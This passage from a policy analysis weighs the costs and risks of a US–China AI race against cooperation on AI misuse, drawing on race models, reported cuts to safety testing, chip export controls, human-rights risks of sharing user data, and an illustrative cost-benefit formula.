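α is how quickly a firm's profit grows with its own progress, and β is how quickly that profit shrinks with its rival's progress. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs for the level of danger are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Above 1, all-out racing is unstable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between the two, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. If safety research speeds up, raising g to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so restraint becomes possible at lower levels of danger.

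The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model act only to protect their profits. The model is therefore less reassuring about misuse, because a fraud victim's losses barely affect the developer. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the US and China, and governments have more reason than firms to care about victims.

They also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide a new model has time to build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that secrecy makes restraint easier, but the teams in their model choose only once and can't punish cheating. If both results apply to the US–China talks, it is probably safer for the two governments to exchange evidence that each is keeping its promises than detailed evidence of how close the race is.

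In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much faster companies develop AI when they compete than they would under a common rule. In his example, three companies race from AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes them 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would extend the time to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting its speed, would cut the chance only to 53.6%.

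The 75% comes from another group's worked example, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. The comparison between policies is more useful. One company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every company, because its rivals slow down only partly. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, so Gan expects it won't slow the race.

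He also finds that companies would slow to the common pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, since nobody could get ahead. For preventing misuse, this slowdown would not be worth it, because the publications would also reach criminals. He notes that they would reach foreign rivals too.

There is little direct evidence of how people behave in an AI race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a game in pairs. In each round a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely, and unsafe moves raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

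In the fullest statistical models, the odds that a player would make an unsafe move were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also took more risks, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, which makes them weaker evidence. Risking only one's own winnings in a game is also very different from a company risking other people's safety.

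### Has competition weakened safety in practice?

The clearest signs of haste come from American companies. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check its newest models, after allowing months for GPT-4. The newspaper named Meta, Google and xAI as OpenAI's rivals. The same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax some requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first check that relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing the model's safety document.

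These cases support the idea that competition shortens testing. It is much less clear how much harm followed, and nobody appears to have traced a particular crime to a shortened test.

Politicians and companies have used competition with China to argue against regulation. The law professor Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri cites a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google said policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

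But the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, so fear of China was evidently not enough to pass the most sweeping proposal. Many opponents of AI rules also dislike regulation for other reasons, so they might not have supported stricter rules even if China had been far behind.

Abiri argues that giving up rules brings very little benefit, because leads disappear within months and good rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. His point about short leads fits the recent evidence on hacking. The claim that rules help companies has weaker support, since much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules, and a pollution limit doesn't usually require a company to hold back its best product.

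Testing itself looks cheap. The blogger Scott Alexander estimates that it adds about a thousandth to the cost of training a model, or $1 million on a $1 billion training run. If that is roughly right, the expense is no reason to skip testing. Delay is a stronger objection, because two months of testing would use up half of a four-month lead. The estimate also leaves out the largest potential cost, which is withholding a model that fails.

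Chinese companies have nearly caught up with US companies under binding requirements, which also counts against the claim that rules make a country uncompetitive. But those requirements are weakest for open-weight models, which have spread most widely abroad.

Companies do sometimes slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By then, the breach had already done damage. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the public needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". He also wanted companies to use the extra time to build preventative controls, which he thought were still missing.

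Anthropic went further on 30 November 2026, when it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend), and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

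He called six weeks "substantial" because the top American companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of a six-to-12-month lead, and about a third of a four-month lead in hacking. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement had about doubled in a year. At that pace, six weeks brings about as much progress as 12 weeks did a year earlier.

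The delay is good evidence that a leading company can show some restraint without serious harm to its business. Because OpenAI and Google can keep going, the delay may barely reduce the United States' lead, but it may also do little to slow the development of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors didn't seem to punish the company, though one day's trading is weak evidence for a company that had gone public only 11 days earlier.

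Competition can improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of AI's risks depends on how developers build it, and he wants companies to compete on safety in a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. Both effects are plausible, but Amodei's evidence that competition improves safety is mostly anecdotal.

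### Countries or companies?

If American companies are only a few months apart, their nearest rivals are usually each other. Amodei himself wrote in September that "commercial incentives" can spur a race to the bottom. American companies would therefore still have reasons to hurry even if every Chinese laboratory closed.

In the race model, the rival that most limits a leader's safety is the one with the lowest D/e, the number of months it is behind divided by its hostility, because that rival is the most tempted to undercut the leader. A distant rival can therefore matter more than a near one. In an invented example, an American rival is three months behind with a hostility of 0.3, and a Chinese rival is eight months behind with a hostility of 1. Their ratios are 10 and 8, so the Chinese rival limits the leader's safety more. If the American rival's hostility is 0.5 instead, its ratio falls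 to 6 and it becomes the tighter limit. This is why someone who considers a Chinese victory disastrous can reasonably care about a distant Chinese competitor.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, called the AI race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2025 essay. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he says the strong version of the race story assumes, among other things, that AI can speed up AI research and that the leader can then keep its advantage indefinitely. He does think it plausible that AI will eventually allow such a lasting advantage.

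Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that China does not yet seem bent on reaching superintelligence first. An earlier paper by two of them, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), warns that racing makes a rival more likely to race. If so, American companies that describe China as an all-out competitor could help make it one. These companies also stand to gain from this description. Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and both effects would help Meta.

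Chinese companies do compete at the frontier, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the race exists only in American speeches. Kimi K3 briefly ranked third in the world, and GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at attacking Chrome. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

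Chinese companies can compete hard on products even if their government has not decided to race to superintelligence. Product competition matters more for misuse, because a scammer or hacker can use any capable model, whatever its developer's ultimate goal.

Washington could set a minimum testing period for all American companies without Beijing's agreement, so none would lose ground to another American company by testing properly. They could lose ground to Chinese companies, but a two-month requirement would delay them by at most two months, and by less if they already test for part of that time.

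### What households pay

Much of what people call the cost of the AI race would exist without a race, because companies would build data centres even if the US and Chinese governments got along. The cost of racing is the difference between what households pay now and what they would pay if the same technology arrived under less rivalry. Nobody has measured that difference, but a few figures give a sense of its scale.

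Lost trade is the easiest cost to see. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter that ended in April 2025, after the US government required licences to sell its H20 chip to China. Shareholders bore that cost directly, including people who own the shares through a pension. Nvidia may have recovered some of it later by selling other customers chips that would have gone to China.

Retaliation could cost more. In October 2025, China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, the metals used in motors and electronics, ten days after the United States extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. The two governments suspended both measures the next month. If the controls had lasted, cars and appliances might have become more expensive, but any estimate of that cost would have to separate the effects of the chip dispute from those of the wider trade war.

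Enforcing export controls is cheap by comparison. The Commerce Department's export office had a budget of about $191 million in 2024, or roughly $1.50 per American household, for all export controls. Companies also spend money checking their customers, but there is no good estimate of the total.

In China, the rivalry has made self-sufficiency in chips more urgent. In May 2024 the government set up a 344 billion yuan fund for the chip industry, about 245 yuan ($34) a person. The fund invests this money, so the public may get some or all of it back. China was subsidising chipmakers long before the AI race, and it is unclear how much smaller the fund would have been without American controls.

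Households may notice the rush most in their electricity bills. PJM, which runs the power grid for about 65 million people in the eastern United States, pays power stations to commit to being available when demand is high. Its independent market monitor found that data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of these commitments for 2025–26. Spread evenly across the people PJM serves, that is about $143 each, although businesses pay part of it.

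The race accounts for only part of the $143. The figure covers all data centres, including those that stream films, and AI companies would want more power even without a race. The speed of the build-out matters because demand can grow faster than anyone can build power stations and lines. If a slower build-out had cut the $143 to $100, for example, the race would account for $43, but there is no sound estimate of its actual share.

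### The risk of war

A race could make war between the United States and China more likely. Rendall and colleagues argue that it would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

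They also give reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a cyberattack might not stop a rival's programme. Bombing data centres in a country with nuclear weapons would be extremely risky. The danger would grow if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

Even a small increase in the risk could outweigh every other cost of racing. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion. If racing raised the annual chance of war by one in 1,000, the expected cost would be

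$10 trillion × 0.001 = $10 billion a year,

before counting any deaths. An increase of only about one in 11,000 would match the AI-related fraud losses that Americans reported to the FBI for 2025.

There is no sound way to estimate how much an AI race changes the probability of an attack on Taiwan. The race might even lower it, since a clear American lead could deter an attack instead of provoking one.

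## What would cooperation cost, and would it last?

Working with China against AI misuse would cost very little public money. The main risks are that officials might give away secrets, that Beijing might ask for concessions, that only one side might keep its promises, and that the governments might endanger innocent people by sharing their data. China has cut off talks with the United States before, so the benefits could also end suddenly.

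### What sharing could give away

A detailed test of a dangerous ability can contain instructions for it, so explaining a hacking test to Chinese officials may teach China's military hackers something that helps them harm the people they attack.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, offers a rule of thumb for limiting this risk. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, Americans should probably want even an adversary to use it. Where a technical exchange looks too risky, he proposes that the two sides discuss only their general approach to testing.

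Sheehan doesn't say how to measure either percentage, but a simple calculation shows what the rule implies. Let N be the yearly harm that criminals and terrorists do with Chinese models, and S the harm that the Chinese state does with them. Suppose the technique stops a quarter of N, and that both harms grow in line with the models' abilities. N then falls to 0.75 × 1.02 = 0.765 of its old level. S rises by 2%, because safeguards don't restrain a government that controls the model. Sharing reduces the total if

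0.235 N > 0.02 S, or S < 11.75 N.

Sharing the technique in Sheehan's example is therefore worthwhile unless state use does about 12 times as much harm as criminal use. If a technique instead made a model 5% safer and 5% more capable, harm from criminal use (N) would barely fall, and sharing would be worthwhile only if criminals did more than 20 times as much harm as the state.

It can be hard to tell in advance whether a safety technique also has military uses. For example, training a model to follow its developer's instructions more reliably helps it refuse criminals' requests, but armies also want obedient models.

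Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, is more specific about what to keep secret. He would let the two sides discuss how to organise a "red team", the people who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix it. He would not have them explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist knowledge they feed into models in fields such as biology. He wants US officials to consult AI companies to avoid accidentally revealing commercial or national security secrets, but warns that the companies have their own interests. A company might, for example, call a test result secret because it is embarrassing.

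Sharing data about attacks carries a different risk, because the recipient can learn a working method from a sample of malicious code and can infer from a quick warning how much the sender can see. Officials can remove most of the danger of disclosing software flaws by waiting for a fix before telling Beijing, but they can't wait if an attack has already begun.

In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire described a nuclear precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival. The United States developed a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code, and cooperated quietly with the Russians on it. A better lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, but few AI techniques separate safety from capability so cleanly.

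American officials also hope to learn from China. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former US export control attaché in Beijing, who said talks give Washington "visibility into where China is going", including its failures. She also asked whether Americans want to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials have good reason to say little in the talks, since they can read these remarks too.

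### Chips for safety

Beijing might ask for advanced chips in return for its help. Under a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would relax its export controls and China would promise stronger safeguards. Singer says Washington rightly rejected this idea in 2024 and should reject it again. Sheehan thinks the deal would fail even if China kept to the letter of it. AI safety problems change constantly and need sustained effort, he argues, and a government that acts only to get chips will make a half-hearted effort. If chips are all Chinese officials want, he would walk away.

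Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, is more willing to trade. He supported the chip controls when they began, but changed his mind after an eight-day visit to China in 2026, where many people raised AI safety with him unprompted. He told The Wire China that these conversations were not an exhaustive survey. His Chinese translator had warned him that the Communist Party had little willingness to do anything but accelerate.

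Mallaby would manage the rivalry with China through deterrence, as the United States did with the Soviet Union, and keep AI from criminals and terrorists through a joint non-proliferation regime. Both governments would review powerful models before release, roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and neither would allow companies to publish the models' weights. He argues that the rest of the world would have to accept these rules because no other country can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology. In return, other countries would get access to AI, much as countries that gave up nuclear weapons got civilian nuclear power.

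He wouldn't give up the chip controls unilaterally, but he thinks loosening or removing them to secure the deal would be "a trade worth considering", because the controls have left China only about six months behind.

McGuire told Mallaby on the podcast that managing AI jointly with China would be "profoundly more risky" than keeping a large American lead. He says Beijing believes the United States used arms control to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War. He also expects chip export controls to hurt China more over time. By his account, Huawei's best chip is about five times worse than Nvidia's and, based on Huawei's own plans, will be 17 times worse in two years. Since no government wants terrorists to have biological weapons, McGuire sees no need to give China anything in return for its help against them.

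Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith objects to the nuclear comparison. Inspectors can tell a bomb from a power station, but the same AI model can help both a vaccine researcher and a terrorist, so negotiators would struggle to define what a treaty should forbid. Mallaby reported this objection himself and said he wasn't certain of his position.

How much the United States would lose from a deal depends partly on how well its export controls work. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) and Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) both argue that controls alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI. If so, Washington would lose less by relaxing them than McGuire fears, but Beijing would also gain less and might promise less in return. Bresnick, in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*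 (2026), fears that Washington is already giving up long-term advantage for short-term stability.

The United States has already offered China some chips without getting safeguards. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips there in exchange for 25% of the revenue. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish think tank, warned that the sales would strengthen China's military. FDD (2025) described the H200 as nearly six times as powerful as the best chip Nvidia could previously sell to China. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States had got little in return for chips China didn't want.

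China does seem to want the controls lifted. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), said the controls upset Chinese officials more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan. Beijing may resent the controls as a whole but still prefer its companies to buy Chinese chips over H200s. In that case, offering H200s in exchange for cooperation would add very little safety, and the concessions China values most, such as access to chipmaking equipment, would be a much greater sacrifice for the United States.

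Washington also couldn't take back chips it had already delivered if China later broke its promise. Rented computing power would be safer to trade, because an American cloud company can switch it off. But the company would have to know who its customers are, and Mallaby doubts that cloud companies always do.

If the United States ever trades chips, it should ask for something it can see and that China wouldn't do anyway. A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models comes closest, since anyone can see a release. Mallaby thinks China might restrict such models at home to protect its own stability but still let companies publish them abroad. Washington would have to accept the same ban, and McGuire points out that American free-speech law could make that difficult.

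### Uneven compliance

If one country restrains its companies and the other doesn't, the harm to the first country depends on what the two agreed to. Suppose American models refuse to help make pathogens but Chinese models don't. An attacker will use a Chinese model, as they probably would without an agreement, so Americans are no less safe than before. American companies may lose some customers, and researchers may lose some legitimate help. If the United States capped the training of new models and China secretly kept going, Americans could lose their lead. So it makes sense to start with promises that do little damage if the other side breaks them.

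Some promises are also much easier to check than others:

| Promise | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| Public models refuse dangerous requests | Yes, by sending test requests |
| Companies don't publish dangerous models' weights | Yes, because a release is public |
| Companies publish safety results | Yes, but not whether the results are honest |
| Governments report serious incidents | Only if someone else discovers the incident |
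| Laboratories keep unreleased models secure | No |
| Armies follow the same limits | No |

Checking whether a model refuses dangerous requests doesn't require many tests. Suppose a developer promises that its model will block 95% of them, and testers get 15 of 100 past it. If the promise were true, and each request had the same independent chance of getting through, 15 or more would get through in only about one in 7,000 such tests. But the developer could give a different model to its own government, or loosen the safeguards on an online service after the test.

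Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results with any release over the past year. Chinese researchers seem to be taking the subject more seriously, since their monthly output of papers on frontier model safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Singer adds that an Anthropic co-founder called the results of Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks similar to his own company's. However, good research doesn't oblige a company to delay a dangerous release.

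Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and didn't see a path to cooperation at the moment. Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, predict in Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024) that Beijing would trade the appearance of cooperation for American technology, break the agreement, and then demand more in return for keeping it.

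They cite four examples. In 2006 China agreed to build its nuclear power programme around a reactor from the American company Westinghouse. Entities tied to the Chinese government stole the company's designs over the next decade, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. China voted for UN sanctions on North Korea but, they say, ignored requests to stop sanctioned oil from reaching the country. They also accuse China of withholding vital information early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and of building new coal plants while making climate pledges.

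These cases bear on different parts of an AI agreement. The Westinghouse affair is a reason to be wary of sharing designs, but a weak argument against a phone line. The North Korean case is a closer parallel, because China had promised to act against third parties and apparently didn't do enough. The pandemic is the most worrying precedent for the incident channel, which would depend on a government reporting bad news early. De la Bruyère and Picarsic also say the virus probably came from a Chinese laboratory. Its origin remains disputed, but their point about withheld information doesn't depend on it.

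China's record on climate is more mixed. Mallaby credits it with cleaning up city air and supplying a large share of the world's solar panels, while McGuire replies that it burns more coal each year. Both could be true if China mainly does what suits its own economy. That possibility is a reason to prefer AI safeguards that China would want to adopt for its own benefit.

Sheehan thinks the talks are meant to build confidence that the other side understands the technology and its risks, and that they don't need trust to do this. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, American officials can often find out whether they have worked on it by asking detailed questions. The answers don't guarantee that China will act, but they help American officials predict what it will do.

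Beijing has reasons to doubt Washington too. The United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, reversed itself in July and approved the more powerful H200 in December. Trump's officials wouldn't enforce the worldwide chip rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, and formally cancelled it in November 2026, so a Chinese negotiator could fairly ask whether an American promise will survive the next election.

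Both governments can limit their losses by exchanging information in small steps. If one side reports several incidents and hears nothing back, it can stop reporting.

### Who counts as a terrorist?

The people most at risk from an exchange of user data would not be represented in the talks. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, warned that the two countries disagree about the values AI rules should reflect. They also disagree about who is a terrorist. The United States listed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It removed the group from its terrorist exclusion list in 2020, saying there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that the group still existed. Beijing objected and still calls the group a threat.

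China has suffered terrorist attacks, including one in 2014 in which attackers with knives killed 31 people at Kunming railway station. But its counter-terrorism law, in force since 2016, covers advocacy as well as violence, and requires internet companies to help the police decrypt data. Regional rules issued in Xinjiang in 2017 treated veils and "abnormal" beards as signs of extremism. The UN human rights office concluded in August 2022 that China's use of such vague laws had led to large-scale arbitrary detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims, possibly amounting to crimes against humanity. China rejects that conclusion.

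Ordinary online behaviour can also look suspicious to the Chinese police. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from Xinjiang and reported in 2019 that the app flagged people for using any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp and virtual private networks. A Uyghur student abroad who asks an American AI model how to get around an internet filter might therefore look like a malicious user.

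Similar cooperation has put people at risk before. In 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo account to send a foreign website his government's instructions for covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen killings. Yahoo gave Chinese authorities information about the account, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. In 2002 the United States let Chinese officials question Uyghur prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. It eventually released all 22 Uyghurs it held there, but sent them to countries other than China because it feared China would mistreat them.

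AI records could reveal more than an email account, since people ask chatbots about their health, legal problems and politics. Automatic sharing would also expose many people by mistake. Suppose 100 of a company's 100 million users are planning serious attacks. A very good detector might catch 90 of them and wrongly flag only 0.1% of everyone else. That would still be about 100,000 innocent people, or more than 1,100 for each attacker caught. Sending the whole list abroad would do far more harm than having staff check each case first.

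The UN convention against cybercrime has drawn criticism for similar reasons. Countries can use it to request electronic evidence about any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years under their own law. Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that such crimes can include peaceful criticism of a government. The convention lets a country refuse a request that appears to target someone's political opinions, but critics say its safeguards depend too much on national law. China signed the convention when it opened for signature in October 2025, but the United States did not.

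American surveillance is also a concern. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants, and messages from Americans who write to them are collected too. A court opinion published in 2023 showed that the FBI had improperly searched this data for 133 people arrested in connection with protests over the killing of George Floyd and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Trump's September 2025 memorandum on domestic terrorism listed "anti-capitalism" and "anti-Christianity" among the common threads in political violence. If China passed on data about Americans who used Chinese models, US agencies might get information that would normally require a warrant. American courts and newspapers can expose such abuses, which Chinese ones seldom can, but they exposed the FBI's searches only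 after they had happened.

The governments could avoid much of this danger by limiting the exchange to particular acts, such as locking a hospital's records or seeking a pathogen, instead of using terms like "terrorism" or "malicious use". Sharing only technical traces would also help, but even a network address may identify someone in China, where people must register for internet service under their real names. Staff would therefore need to check that an address belongs to an attacker's server, not a person's home. Requests for names could go through the two countries' legal assistance agreement, in force since 2001, so that lawyers and, where necessary, a court could review them. This route would be slower, and some suspects would escape.

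### Would the talks survive a dispute?

When China suspended drug talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, it also cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended four other kinds of cooperation, including work on transnational crime and legal assistance in criminal cases. Police would need both to pursue a gang that used AI for extortion. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that the two countries agreed to restore their military hotline in November 2023 but made little use of it. A new working group on crisis communication met for the first time on 2–3 November 2026.

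The break in 2022–23 lasted 15 months. A channel that closed for that long every five years would still be open 75% of the time, but it would close during confrontations, when each government is most likely to blame the other for a criminal's attack.

The new American chip rule tested the AI talks before they had properly begun. It limits data centres that serve Chinese-owned companies to 12 million units of processing performance, according to The National Law Review. An H200 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 chips, far fewer than companies use to train a frontier model. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027.

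| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | Washington releases the chip rule |
| 17 November | China's foreign and commerce ministries protest |
| 19 November | The rule takes effect, and Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 24 November | China extends its pause on some mineral export curbs |
| 25 November | Washington announces plans for a 20% tariff on China |
| 27 November | Planned date of the AI exchange |
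| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce expires |
| 27 January 2027 | China's pause on the mineral curbs ends |

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The rule took effect on schedule (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the date), yet China's account of that day's summit promised more cooperation on AI. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose agencies had helped draft the rule, sat beside Trump at the meeting (NDTV, *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*).

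China's restraint is encouraging, but it may not last. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* suggests that Xi wants calm before a leadership congress in 2027. It also quotes Zhou Mi, a commerce ministry researcher, who said China was "having some patience" and still had many options. China extended its pause on mineral curbs by only two months, to roughly the end of the trade truce, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), so its restraint could face a harder test in January. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* reported that Washington may tighten its controls again if it confirms that some of the most advanced chips have reached China.

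Negotiators' good intentions won't prevent such disputes, because other pressures also shape American policy. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, the Commerce Department issued its rule after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, while its secretary faced growing demands to act.

Many Chinese officials suspect that the safety talks are part of the effort to hold China back. Thorbecke cites a warning about this from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster. In July 2026 Xi said people must keep AI under control, but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", which is how Beijing describes American chip controls. The foreign ministry supports the dialogue on the basis of respect, fairness and reciprocity, and wants the United Nations to have a central role in AI rules (Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important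 pathway' for global governance*).

The suspicion is reasonable. McGuire, for one, wants to put more pressure on China to accept limits. The US agency that tests Chinese models is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls. A Chinese engineer who described a model's weaknesses to American testers might worry that the information would help officials write the next rule. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that Washington should not use safety talks to limit China's AI abilities. A written promise not to do so would help a little, though China couldn't easily check whether the US was keeping it.

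Some forms of contact will probably last longer than others. Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen informal discussions of AI safety since 2023, a period that includes the two-year gap in official talks. These discussions can preserve personal contacts and technical knowledge, but they can't stop an attack. The incident channel has a good chance of surviving if the governments promise in writing to keep it open during disputes, because it costs almost nothing and both need it most in a crisis. Joint police work is more fragile, since a government can suspend it to show anger without putting itself in immediate danger.

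### Where the two policies conflict

The United States and China can do most of the useful work against criminals without changing who leads in AI. They can answer each other's alerts, compare general testing methods, close attackers' accounts, fix software flaws and screen people who order genetic material. None of this requires either country to slow down or share a model. But cooperation does conflict with the AI race over advanced chips, access to restricted models and open weights.

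A chip that a Chinese laboratory uses for safety tests can also help train a military model, so the United States can't sell chips for safety alone. Keeping the chip controls may reduce misuse for a while. McGuire points out that the best open-weight models come from China, so slowing Chinese AI delays criminals from downloading a more dangerous model. But the controls also make Beijing less willing to restrict those models. Washington has to choose between slowing Chinese AI, which it can do on its own, and seeking restrictions on open-weight models that China might never accept. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the chip restrictions would continue, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

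Restricted models such as Anthropic's Mythos raise a similar conflict, because giving Chinese defenders access could also help Chinese state hackers. Anthropic turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access, and MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the subject out of the talks. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November rule removed an export control on model weights that had been part of Biden's cancelled chip rule. That seems to leave companies more say over who gets access.

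Open-weight models are the hardest case for cooperation. Both governments want developers around the world to build on their country's models, and free downloads attract those developers but also arm criminals. If only one country stopped publishing its most capable models, it would lose users to the other, and attackers would download the other's models. A joint limit could cover only models that pass an agreed threshold for dangerous abilities, which would leave most open models unrestricted. It would still apply to the newest and most attractive ones, so each government would have to give up some influence abroad to protect people in both countries.

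## What evidence would show which policy protects people better?

Nobody has measured whether people are safer when the United States and China cooperate against AI misuse or when they only race. The answer depends on how much harm an agreement would prevent and how much it would cause. Companies, police and government testers could measure most of the quantities involved much better than they do now.

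### A simple comparison

Start with a race and no agreement, then add an agreement against misuse by non-state actors. Its net benefit each year, for people in both countries, is

N × c × b − S × k − M × h.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Yearly harm from non-state actors who use AI | 100 |
| c | Share of N that passes through models the agreement covers | 60% |
| b | Share of that harm the agreement blocks, after some attackers find another way | 20% |
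| S | Yearly harm from states and state-backed attackers | 200 |
| k | Increase in S from knowledge that leaks through the agreement | 5% |
| M | Months of lead the agreement gives up | 0 |
| h | Added harm for each month of lead lost | 1 |

With these numbers, the agreement prevents 100 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 12 units of harm and leaks add 200 × 0.05 = 10, so total harm falls by 2. The next table shows how the result changes when one input is varied at a time.

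| Input | Lower value | Net benefit | Higher value | Net benefit | Breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 50 | −4 | 200 | +14 | 83 |
| c | 20% | −6 | 90% | +8 | 50% |
| b | 5% | −7 | 50% | +20 | 17% |
| S | 100 | +7 | 400 | −8 | 240 |
| k | 0.5% | +11 | 15% | −18 | 6% |
| M | 0 months | +2 | 6 months | −4 | 2 months |

Changing any of the inputs can reverse the answer, because the benefit was small. The share of harm blocked and the leak matter most, and both depend on what the governments agree to. If they exchange only alerts and server addresses, the leak might be 0.5%, and the agreement would break even by blocking less than 2% of the harm it covers. If they exchange detailed hacking tests and the leak is 15%, the agreement would have to block half of that harm to break even.

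The formula leaves out innocent people whom the governments wrongly flag, and counting them would lower the benefit. It also leaves out any retaliation against the wrong country that an incident channel prevents, and counting that would raise the benefit.

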